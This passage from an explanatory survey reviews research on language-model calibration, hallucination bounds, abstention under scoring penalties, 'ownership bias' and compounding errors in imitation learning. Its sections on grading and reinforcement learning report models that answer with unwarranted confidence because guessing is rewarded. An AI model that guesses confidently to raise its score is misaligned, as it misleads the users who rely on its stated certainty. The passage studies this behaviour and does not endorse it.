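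and rescales, where $g$ is the probability that a response continuing with that token will end up giving the most common answer. Suppose the model in the example is too confident that the answer is Paris. The first token "Paris" has a $g$ of 1, so the factor is 0.64. For "Rome", $g$ is 0 and the factor is 1. "It's" could begin either answer, so $g$ is 0.7 and the factor is 0.75.

They prove that a small circuit added to the network can compute this adjustment if it has access to $c$ and $g$, but they don't prove that training would produce one. They conjecture that a base model will be semantically calibrated on a set of questions if it could easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. The model would have to predict how likely it is to say Paris before it starts writing, but it wouldn't have to identify the right answer.

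The conjecture gives no reason to expect calibration when a model can't predict its answer without working through the problem. It also doesn't cover training on an objective other than log loss, such as a reward.

### Tests on open models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They took questions from two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. They asked for the answer as a word or number, as a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after a chain of thought (written working that leads to the answer). They sampled 50 responses to each question and measured calibration with SmoothECE, using a fixed smoothing width of 0.05 instead of the automatic one.

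Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer, and more accurate base models were not better calibrated. A small model answers fewer questions correctly, but its samples also differ from one another more often.

On multiple-choice tests, by contrast, Kadavath and colleagues found that larger models were better calibrated. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was much better calibrated than OpenAI's earlier GPT-3.5. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. However, the two models differ in more than size, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of scale.

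The table gives calibration errors on OpenMathInstruct for Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The instruction-tuned versions were post-trained to follow instructions.

| Form of response | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Word or number | 0.017 to 0.030 | 0.941 to 0.951 |
| Full sentence | 0.017 to 0.031 | 0.490 to 0.507 |
| Chain of thought | 0.202 to 0.230 | 0.099 to 0.154 |

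The errors around 0.95 seem too large to come from overconfidence alone, because they require nearly unanimous samples that are almost always wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues note that Qwen models often wrote out their working even when told to reply with a single word, and they discarded those responses. The remaining responses may not represent how the models usually answer. The errors for full sentences, at about 0.5, are still more than 15 times as large as those of the base models.

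Across all the families, many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually by being overconfident. Reinforcement learning gives a simple reason for this. Suppose a model has two candidate answers to each of many questions, and the first is right 60% of the time and the second 40%. The model will be right 52% of the time if it samples them in those proportions, and 60% of the time if it always gives the first. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore favours always giving the first. The model becomes more accurate, but it ends up with a semantic confidence of 100% and an accuracy of 60%, so its samples no longer show its uncertainty.

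*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reviews earlier research on other possible causes. One study found that the models developers use to score responses during RLHF often favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct. Another found that training on human preferences makes a model ignore alternative answers that may be right.

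### One model through three stages

Post-training usually includes supervised fine-tuning, which is also imitation, so comparing a base model with a finished chat model doesn't show whether imitation or reward worsened calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model: the base model, the same model after supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations, and that fine-tuned model after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the preferred response in each pair.

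The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated. The theory predicts this difference, since pretraining and fine-tuning use the log loss and DPO doesn't. The result also fits the blind guesses that Kang and colleagues found after fine-tuning, since the models' probabilities accurately predicted how those guesses would turn out.

This is only one lineage, though, and other evidence is less favorable to supervised fine-tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study that identified instruction tuning and the use of machine-written training data as the main causes of miscalibration. Developers can also continue fine-tuning past the point where the loss on new examples is lowest, as they sometimes do with image classifiers. Gekhman's runs of 50 passes through the data, which reduced accuracy on new questions, may be an example.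 The argument from unused savings would then no longer apply, even though the training was pure imitation.

### Chains of thought

Base models that wrote a chain of thought were poorly calibrated and underconfident on both sets of mathematics problems. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, yet only a modest share of samples agreed on it. If 60% of samples give an answer that is right nearly every time, semantic confidence is 60% but accuracy is close to 100%.

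Whether this is a serious fault depends on how someone uses the model. Anyone who samples many responses and takes the most common answer should be more than 60% confident in it. But a user who sees a single response has about a 60% chance of getting the right answer, so the figure is roughly correct for them.

Instruction-tuned models with a chain of thought were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct. In the Qwen3 results above, they were still better calibrated than the base models were with a chain of thought, so post-training doesn't worsen calibration in every setting.

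Nakkiran and colleagues also tested their explanation of why reasoning breaks calibration. For five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model and all three forms of response, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's distribution of final answers on GSM8K directly from the question. In the chain-of-thought cases, the add-on had to predict the answers the model would reach without producing the working. They then compared the distance between the predicted and actual distributions with the model's calibration error.

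Models whose answers were easy to predict in this way were also well calibrated. Predictions and calibration were both poor for chain-of-thought responses and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences. This supports the conjecture, but there were only 15 data points, and most of the pattern is a difference between answers with and without a chain of thought. Something else about long responses could have caused both problems.

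### The chat format and a model's own answers

Chat models use a template, a set of markers that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. Base models normally run without one, so comparisons of base and chat models had usually changed both the training and the format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two by running instruction-tuned models on MMLU with and without the template. They used six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters.

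They also tried four ways of reading a model's confidence. The table gives the ECE for each, averaged over the six models.

| Source of the confidence | Base | Instruction-tuned, no template | Instruction-tuned, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Words, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
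| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Most of the deterioration in calibration came with instruction tuning. Measured by letter probabilities, instruction tuning without the template raised accuracy by 3.7 points and calibration error by 13.1 points. Adding the template raised the error by another 2.7 points. On this measure, calibration worsened at both steps in all six models. With P(True), however, adding the template reduced the error in three of the six. These comparisons treat post-training as a single step, so they can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning.

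The table also shows that the good result for base models is narrow. Their letter probabilities were off by about 6 points on average, but their stated percentages were off by 39. Part of the difference comes from a harsher test. For every method except letter probabilities, the researchers showed the model each of the four options in turn and asked how likely it was to be right. Three of the four were always wrong, so a model that expressed complete confidence in every option would be off by 75 points. The error in the stated percentages therefore partly measures how readily a model endorses any answer it is given.

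Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They put the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, or in the user's turn, and asked the instruction-tuned models for their confidence. The models were more confident when the answer was in their own turn, by an average of 16 points with P(True), 18 with percentages and 27 with words. The confidences for the four options should add up to 100%, but their average sum was between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the answers were in the assistant's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's turn.

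The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and other questions without listed options, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, where it ranged from 8 to 22 points. The prompts for stated percentages also differed in wording, with one asking about "your answer" and the other about "the answer", which could account for some of the gap in stated confidence.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call the effect "ownership bias". They suggest that the model relies on having given an answer as evidence that it was confident in it, since otherwise it would have given a different one. However, the researchers had supplied the answers in the assistant's turn, and most of them were wrong, so the model was responding to an answer's position in the conversation and not to any record of having chosen it.

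This resembles self-delusion. In fine-tuning conversations, the assistant's answers are presumably right most of the time. A model that has learned to predict such conversations therefore has reason to treat an answer in the assistant's turn as probably right, even without other evidence for it. Kadavath and colleagues pointed out that models in their set-up couldn't distinguish tokens they had written from tokens someone else had supplied. The chat template marks that distinction, and G. and Lindsey first saw a model respond to it after supervised fine-tuning. If this explanation is right, some of the overconfidence that appears in post-training is itself a product of imitation. Measuring ownership bias separately after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning could test this, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues didn't do so.

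### Where the calibration of base models stops

The theory assumes that the questions resemble the training text. *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) showed that calibration can worsen when they don't. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned two earlier language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on labelled examples to choose among fixed answers. In one task, RoBERTa learned to pick the most plausible continuation of a short description. On new examples from the same source, it was right 82% of the time, with an ECE of 1.8 points. On a harder set designed to defeat such models, its accuracy fell to 42% and its ECE rose to 11.9 points. Its confidence also fell, but not enough to match the drop in accuracy.

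A second kind of mismatch arises when the training text is wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues say their theory allows base models to be miscalibrated on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. But Kadavath and colleagues found that their largest models were well calibrated on these questions when the questions came with lettered options. Listing the true answer next to the popular one may be enough to change what a model predicts, because people who write out both answers are often about to correct the mistake.

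All the strong results for base models come from questions with a definite answer, and from probabilities that a user would have to extract or estimate. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled each question 50 times at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Many applications use a lower temperature to make responses more predictable, which affects the samples as if the model's confidence had been artificially raised. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that assigns next-token probabilities of 70% and 30% to two one-word answers would give the first about 84% of the time, though that answer would be no more likely to be right.

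Agents work under conditions that differ from these tests in most of the ways that matter. An agent usually takes one action at each step, whereas the tests compared 50 sampled answers, and its model has usually been through post-training. It may also write pages of reasoning before it acts, and even the base models' sampled answers were no longer calibrated after far less reasoning than that.

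## Whether a calibrated predictor can still act overconfidently

Suppose someone asks a base model when a village hall opened, and the model gives four different years a probability of 25% each. If the model is right about a quarter of the time on such questions, it is well calibrated. But it writes by sampling one token after another, so its reply will name a single year in the wording people use for dates they know, such as "The hall opened in 1926," without mentioning the 25% probability. About three in four such replies will be false, and they will sound as confident as the true ones.

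Predictive calibration, which includes next-token and semantic calibration, concerns the probabilities behind a model's text, while behavioural calibration concerns what the model does with them. The good results for base models are about predictive calibration, but Gao's argument, with the clone that pays from one of four accounts at random, is about behaviour. The same model can have calibrated probabilities and still act overconfidently, so much of the apparent contradiction between the two views disappears.

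It is still unclear whether confident guessing comes from imitation itself or from how developers later grade and reward answers. It is also unclear whether a model's uncertainty influences its decisions. If it does, or could, developers may only need to change how the model decides. They have a harder problem if the model has no usable estimate of its chances of success. A model that is well calibrated on its first answer can still be prone to self-delusion, which concerns what it writes after committing to that answer.

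### Facts that appear only once in the training text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a calibrated model must make false statements at a rate that depends on its training text. The proof concerns factoids, which are arbitrary claims such as what someone ate for lunch last Tuesday. A factoid may be true or false, and it can't be worked out from other facts. The paper calls a model calibrated if the factoids it generates with a given probability, such as one in a million each, have that same probability on average in text written by people.

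The proof relies on an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose each document in a collection states one fact, and 20% of the documents state a fact found nowhere else in the collection. Any document could have been the last to arrive, and in 20% of cases its fact would have been new. So about 20% of future documents should also state a fact that the collection lacks.

A model that predicts those documents well has to reserve about 20% of its probability for factoids that weren't in its training data. It can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly everything it writes from that reserve will be false. A model that reserved nothing would avoid these errors, but it would be miscalibrated, because it would assign no probability to a fifth of what people go on to write.

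Let $M$ be the share of training documents whose fact appears only once, $n$ the number of documents, and $\rho$ the ratio of true factoids to false ones. Kalai and Vempala's main bound holds with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; M - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{3\rho}{\varepsilon} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

With a million documents, an $M$ of 20%, a million false factoids for every true one and an $\varepsilon$ of 1%, the last two terms are about 0.0003 and 0.0062. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore hallucinate in at least 19.3% of its documents. A model that never hallucinated would have a miscalibration of at least 0.193, on a scale from 0 to 1.

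Some of the assumptions only simplify the problem or make it easier for the model: the training text contains no errors, each document states at most one factoid, and the world doesn't change. The argument depends on two others. False factoids must greatly outnumber true ones, and the unseen factoids must be "regular", meaning that after training they are all equally likely to be true and have the same expected frequency. Someone who eats the same lunch every day violates the second condition, because a model could learn the habit and correctly guess what they ate on a day it hasn't seen.

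The bound depends heavily on the regularity condition. Kalai and Vempala also give a bound that assumes equal chances of being true but not equal frequencies, and its third term is $n$ times as large. In the example, that term grows from 0.0003 to 300, so the bound is far below zero and rules nothing out. *Innovation* (2026) makes this point about large training sets and derives other lower bounds to complement the original ones.

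*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) found that the strength of the relationship varied considerably with the model and the data, so the bound is a poor predictor of actual hallucination rates. But its experiments did show the trade-off, since making a model concentrate its probability on facts it had learned well worsened its calibration and reduced its hallucinations.

The theorem does not explain why models invent citations, because published papers usually appear in many places, such as authors' web pages and other papers' references. It also does not explain mistakes in arithmetic, because arithmetic follows rules.

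### Writing statements and judging them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extends the result to other kinds of error, to models that answer prompts, and to training text in which people sometimes say "I don't know". It does this by comparing the task of writing valid statements with that of recognising them.

Imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements from real text and the other half are drawn at random from a set $E$ of plausible errors. Any language model can take the test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of errors in the set, and rejects it otherwise. If $V$ is the set of valid statements, then

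$$\text{error rate in writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate in judging} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a simple measure of miscalibration, the difference between how often the model's own text falls above the threshold and how often real text does. Pretraining should keep $\delta$ small because, as with semantic calibration, a simple rescaling of the probabilities would otherwise reduce the log loss.

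The factor of two comes from counting the judge's two kinds of mistakes. When the judge accepts a false statement, that statement makes up $1/(2|E|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. When the judge rejects valid statements, those statements make up half as much of the test as they do of real text. If $\delta$ is small, the model writes text below the threshold about as often as people do. But valid statements below the threshold each have probability at most $1/|E|$, so they account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of the model's writing. The rest of what it writes below the threshold must be false.

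A model that misjudges 10% of the items will therefore make errors in roughly 20% of its own statements. A model can misjudge items because the facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, or because it represents the problem badly. When asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate attempts. Language models process tokens rather than letters, which makes counting letters awkward, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the single D.

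For birthdays, the newer theorem is also more useful than the original one. Each right date has only 364 wrong alternatives, so the third term of Kalai and Vempala's bound is about 0.82, which makes the bound useless. Suppose a model learns from 100 million question-and-answer pairs, and 20% of them give a birthday that appears only once. Under the newer theorem, a calibrated model must answer at least 18% of such questions wrongly, and some calibrated models would get no more than about 20.1% wrong.

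A finished product can still avoid hallucination. A program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums, and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be very bad at predicting what people write. For one-off facts such as a person's birthday, predictive calibration therefore requires filling in a date as a writer would, while behavioural calibration requires declining to guess.

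Kalai and Vempala interpret the change in GPT-4 during post-training as a loss of calibration in exchange for fewer hallucinations. If they are right, some of the damage people attribute to post-training results from reducing hallucinations. The GPT-4 evidence supports this only weakly, though. It comes from multiple-choice questions, as they point out, and a model can stop inventing birthdays without distorting its probabilities for A, B, C and D.

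### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to withhold its guesses. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang argue that right-or-wrong grading, which gives no credit for admitting ignorance, discourages developers from teaching this. Under such grading, a guess never has a lower expected score than "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If one admits ignorance and the other guesses, the first scores 60 and the second scores about 64, so the second ranks higher despite making about 36 false statements. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used right-or-wrong grading.

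Their remedy is the scoring rule described earlier. The examiner tells the model a confidence threshold $t$ and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $t$. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 (the preprint gives 2, which doesn't match its formula). The table shows the average score for answering, compared with zero for abstaining.

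| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.25 | −0.5 | −2 | −6.5 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes an equivalent scheme that may be easier to explain. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one 0, and an abstention $t$. Subtracting $t$ from each score and dividing by $1-t$ gives the first scheme.

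If the examiner doesn't state the penalty, a model has to guess how cautious the examiner wants it to be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely give a threshold. An agent on a long job would have to estimate how much harm a mistake would do, and a model could do well with stated penalties without being able to make that estimate.

Their argument about grading mainly explains why a developer who wants a high score would prefer a model that guesses. It doesn't establish how much of the guessing in today's models results from that preference. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong, and GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors. OpenAI still released GPT-5-mini, the more cautious model, so accuracy isn't the only consideration in releasing a model.

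### Whether models abstain when they should

Kalai and colleagues tried their scoring on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more as the threshold rose. With a penalty of 1, telling the model about the penalty raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But they still weren't cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering.

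The study also tested a simple safeguard: the model answers the question twice and gives its answer only if it judges the two to be consistent. With ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%. With a stated penalty of 1, it raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55, and the other three models also improved. The models' answers therefore contained information about their reliability that the models hadn't fully used when deciding whether to answer without the safeguard.

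Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found much less adjustment. They gave models questions from school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, and told them the penalty for a wrong answer, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure. The models kept answering almost everything at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed either. Telling them to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

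Wang and colleagues then replaced the models' decisions about when to answer with a simple rule that let an answer through only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold for the penalty. For penalties of 10 or more on HLE, the rule raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09. The other nine models in that comparison also improved. Wang and colleagues conclude that models often estimate their uncertainty well but fail to turn those estimates into a good policy.

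That conclusion is too strong for HLE, where the models' stated confidence was badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.47 and 0.85. All ten models still scored below zero under the rule, worse than if they had always abstained. Much of the gain may also have come from abstaining more often, regardless of which questions the rule blocked. For example, GPT-5-nano's average stated confidence was 51%, so a threshold above 90% would have blocked most of its answers, and its score rose almost to zero. It would be fairer to compare the rule with blocking the same number of answers at random.

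*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* provides stronger evidence that confidence affects decisions. Given the option to abstain from multiple-choice questions, but no stated threshold for doing so, GPT-4o was as likely to abstain as to answer when its rescaled confidence was about 77%. The researchers then altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its activity on 25 questions where it was much more confident in an answer than in abstaining and its activity on 25 where the gap was small. Adding or subtracting this difference while the model worked on 500 other questions changed how often it abstained, from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from shifts in the model's probabilities for answering and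 abstaining, rather than from changes in how it used those probabilities.

A model's confidence can influence its decisions without making them good. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer all of them. On a separate set of questions, its token probabilities had separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If they did as well here, answering the same number of questions, but the ones with the highest confidence, would have given an accuracy above 80%, so the model apparently left much of the information in its confidence unused.

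Prompt wording may explain part of the disagreement between these experiments. In the abstention test, GPT-4o was told that some questions might have no correct option, which was untrue, and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". Given the same instructions, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters still abstained only 4% of the time. One instruction to abstain below a given confidence had little effect on Gemma, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. When the researchers had another model rephrase that instruction in 20 ways, 13 of the new versions produced abstention rates above 80% at a threshold of 100%.

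### Ignorance or failure to act

A model can guess too often because it has no information about its chances of being right, or because it has that information and doesn't act on it. These explanations predict different results, because only the second requires that something measurable in the model, such as its token probabilities, the agreement between its samples or its stated confidence, separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

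| Test | The model doesn't know its chances | It knows but doesn't act on them |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the AUROC of several confidence signals on the questions it answers | All are close to 0.5 | At least one is well above 0.5 |
| Let an outside rule block the answers with the lowest confidence | No better than blocking the same number at random | Clearly better than random blocking |
| Get the model to abstain more, by rewording the prompt or by brief training | The remaining answers are no more accurate | The remaining answers are more accurate |

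The first test needs more than one signal, because poor stated confidence may only mean that the model is bad at putting its uncertainty into numbers. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports an audit of a small Apple model that runs on users' devices. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%, with an AUROC of 0.471, slightly worse than chance. It was confidently wrong on 67.9% of them and also confidently answered questions built on false premises. Three other small models had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. This looks like ignorance, but the models' token probabilities or repeated samples might still contain a useful signal.

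Even well-calibrated stated confidence can be misleading. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compared 15 models on 200 questions, warns that stated confidence may partly reflect how a model follows the prompt rather than its underlying uncertainty. Two of the models had better Brier scores than the human tester, while several did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing despite reasonable accuracy. A model could learn to say 60% on difficult-looking questions without that number affecting whether it answers them.

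For GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions, the evidence favours the second explanation, at least in part, since the signal was strong and the model used it poorly. Gemma's response to the reworded instructions is harder to interpret. The rewording can't have given the model new information about its chances of being right, so it had failed to abstain earlier at least partly because it didn't apply the rule. But at a threshold of 100%, the right policy is to abstain on nearly every question, which requires no self-knowledge. A threshold of 70% or 80% would be a better test, because the model would have to choose which questions to leave unanswered.

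## Whether an imitator's errors grow with the length of the task

Researchers have given two reasons to expect imitators to fail at jobs of several hundred steps, where each step builds on the ones before. The first is that even a small, steady chance of error at each step adds up. The second is that an error can put the model in a situation its demonstrations never covered, where it makes more errors.

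### A steady chance of error

The computer scientist Yann LeCun made the simpler argument on a slide for a 2023 debate, headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (An autoregressive model generates one token at a time.) Suppose each step is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the task. A task of $t$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^t$, which shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows.

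Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use similar assumptions to work out a model's horizon, the longest task it completes with a given success rate $s$. Setting $p^H = s$ and taking logarithms gives $H \ln p = \ln s$, so

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

The 50% horizon is 69 steps at a step accuracy of 99% and 693 steps at 99.9%. Sinha and colleagues find the formula encouraging because a gain of less than one percentage point makes the horizon ten times as long. Each doubling of the horizon requires a smaller gain in step accuracy, which must be 50% for a horizon of 1 step, 71% for 2, 84% for 4, 92% for 8 and 96% for 16. Progress on single-step tests can therefore appear to slow while the length of feasible tasks keeps doubling.

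Agents can often correct their errors, but LeCun's argument also depends on errors being permanent. A coding agent can run its program, see that it crashes, and fix the bug. Suppose an agent gets 99% of its steps right and catches and repairs 90% of its errors before they do any damage. Only one step in a thousand then leaves an unrepaired error, so the agent has the same horizon as one that gets 99.9% of its steps right.

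| Share of errors repaired | Chance of an unrepaired error per step | 50% horizon in steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 69 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 138 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 693 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 6,931 |

An agent has to notice an error before it can repair it. Some errors produce an error message, but to find the rest, the agent has to be less confident about its wrong steps than about its right ones. This is how calibration affects the length of task it can manage. If the agent is as fully confident in half of its errors as in its correct steps, as the invoice clone is in its wrong payments, low confidence can help it find at most the other half, and its horizon stays at 138 steps or less.

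When errors are rare, an agent that doubts even a small share of its correct steps can waste most of its rechecks. Suppose the agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 steps, and rechecks 90% of its wrong steps and 10% of its correct ones. It then rechecks 9 wrong steps and 99 correct ones, so eleven out of twelve rechecks find nothing. That may be acceptable if a recheck means running a test, but not if it means interrupting the user.

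### Errors that lead to unfamiliar situations

The formula assumes that the hundredth step is no harder than the first, but Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that it can be much harder for an imitator. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates this result and proposes a remedy.

Suppose an imitator chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations that the demonstrator visited. A single error can take it into a situation that the demonstrator never visited. Pomerleau met this problem because his recordings never showed the van away from the middle of the road. An agent that installs the wrong version of a library will see error messages that are missing from its demonstrations, because the people it learned from installed the right version. Its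 training doesn't guarantee what it will do next, and in the worst case it errs at every remaining step.

A slip at step $t$ of a task with $T$ steps can therefore spoil $T-t+1$ steps. Multiplying by $\epsilon$ and adding up over all the steps gives about $\epsilon T^2/2$ mistakes. Ross and Bagnell's bound has the same form. Write $J$ for a policy's expected total cost, where each step costs between 0 and 1, $\pi^*$ for the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ for the imitator. Then

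$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon.$$

In a task of 100 steps with an $\epsilon$ of 1 in 1,000, an imitator whose slips stayed isolated would make 0.1 mistakes on average. An imitator that never recovered from its first slip would make about 4.9, and the bound allows up to 10. Doubling the length of the task doubles the 0.1 and nearly quadruples the 4.9.

Ross and colleagues note that some problems really are this bad. They cite an example by Kääriäinen, close to next-token prediction, in which a predictor learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item. When it has to use its own previous output instead, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 leads to about 4.7 mistakes in 100 items.

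Quadratic growth in errors matters when each wrong step does further harm, for example when an agent goes on editing the wrong database for another 500 steps. If one unrepaired mistake is enough to fail the task, the mistakes that follow it don't make the outcome any worse.

The remedy Ross and colleagues propose is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It trains the imitator on the situations that the imitator's own mistakes produce:

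1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let that policy do the task, and ask the expert what they would have done in each situation it reached.
3. Add these answers to the data, train a new policy on everything collected so far, and repeat.

Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small when the expert can quickly put things right. After enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

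$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,T\,\epsilon_N + O(1),$$

where $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could achieve over the situations collected in $N$ rounds, and $O(1)$ is a constant that doesn't grow with the task. The extra cost now grows in proportion to $T$. If the expert can't recover from a mistake either, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the quadratic growth returns. Ross and colleagues taught policies to drive in the racing game Super Tux Kart and to play Super Mario Bros., and report that DAgger did better than earlier methods.

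DAgger needs an expert who will answer questions about situations the learner has created. The writers of a pretraining corpus can't do that, so if imitation from recordings always made errors grow quadratically with the length of the task, it would be a serious problem for language models.

### When recordings are enough

Foster and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an imitator's errors need not grow with the length of the task. Quadratic growth comes from multiplying an error rate per step by the length of the task and by the total reward at stake, which may also grow with the length. Foster and colleagues instead consider the chance that the imitator departs from the expert at any point in the task.

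Until the imitator first departs from what the expert would do, it sees only situations that the expert would also have reached. So the chance that it departs at some point on its own run equals the chance that it would disagree with the expert somewhere on one of the expert's runs. Recordings of the expert are enough to estimate this chance, and after departing, the imitator can lose at most the whole reward.

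Let $n$ be the number of complete demonstrations, $R$ the largest total reward for a task, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that the training can choose from. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, training with the log loss gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $J$ now stands for expected reward, so higher is better. The length of the task doesn't appear. With a million possible policies, 10,000 demonstrations and a reward of 1 for success, the imitator's success rate is at most 1.4 percentage points below the expert's, with 95% confidence, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000. If there is a reward to earn at every step, $R$ grows with the length, and so does the bound, but only in proportion.

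This is consistent with the formula $p^t$, because a given model with a fixed error rate per step will still fail more often on longer tasks. Foster and colleagues compare models trained on tasks of different lengths, each from demonstrations as long as its task. Ten thousand recordings of 5,000 steps contain a hundred times as much data as 10,000 recordings of 50 steps, and in the theory this lowers the error per step enough to make up for the extra steps. Their theorem doesn't cover an agent that learned from one-hour jobs and then receives a job lasting a week.

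Longer recordings help only if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that training on one step also improves the others. With a separate policy for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ would grow with the length of the task, and quadratic growth would return when there is a reward at every step. In that setting, DAgger can still do better than learning from recordings.

The theorem also assumes that the set of possible policies contains the expert's, a condition called realizability. This excludes the cases that concerned Gao. The clerks chose the account using a fact missing from the clone's input, so no setting of the clone's parameters would reproduce their choices. Foster and colleagues therefore reply to the argument about compounding errors, but not to the one about knowledge gaps.

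If the assumption is only roughly true, and the best available policy disagrees with the expert on a small share of steps, training that minimizes the number of wrong actions can lose that share multiplied by both the reward and the length of the task. Training with the log loss avoids the factor of length if the best policy is also close to the expert by a stricter standard that compares whole runs. But a constant mismatch at each step makes whole runs differ more as they get longer, so this standard is harder to meet on long tasks.

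Human writers also don't always continue the same passage in the same way. When an expert's choices vary, the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's shrinks only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving it takes four times as many. If there is a reward at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length. Foster and colleagues prove that no method of imitation can avoid this in the worst case, even one that can question the expert. They also show that the number grows only in proportion to the task's length when no single action makes much difference to the final reward.

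In their experiments, the imitator was a network of the same design as the expert, so realizability held. They varied the length of two tasks, making a simulated stick figure walk and playing the Atari game BeamRider, from 50 to 500 steps. As the tasks got longer, the imitator's shortfall hardly changed for the stick figure and became slightly smaller in BeamRider. In a game of steering a car around obstacles, the shortfall grew slightly with length.

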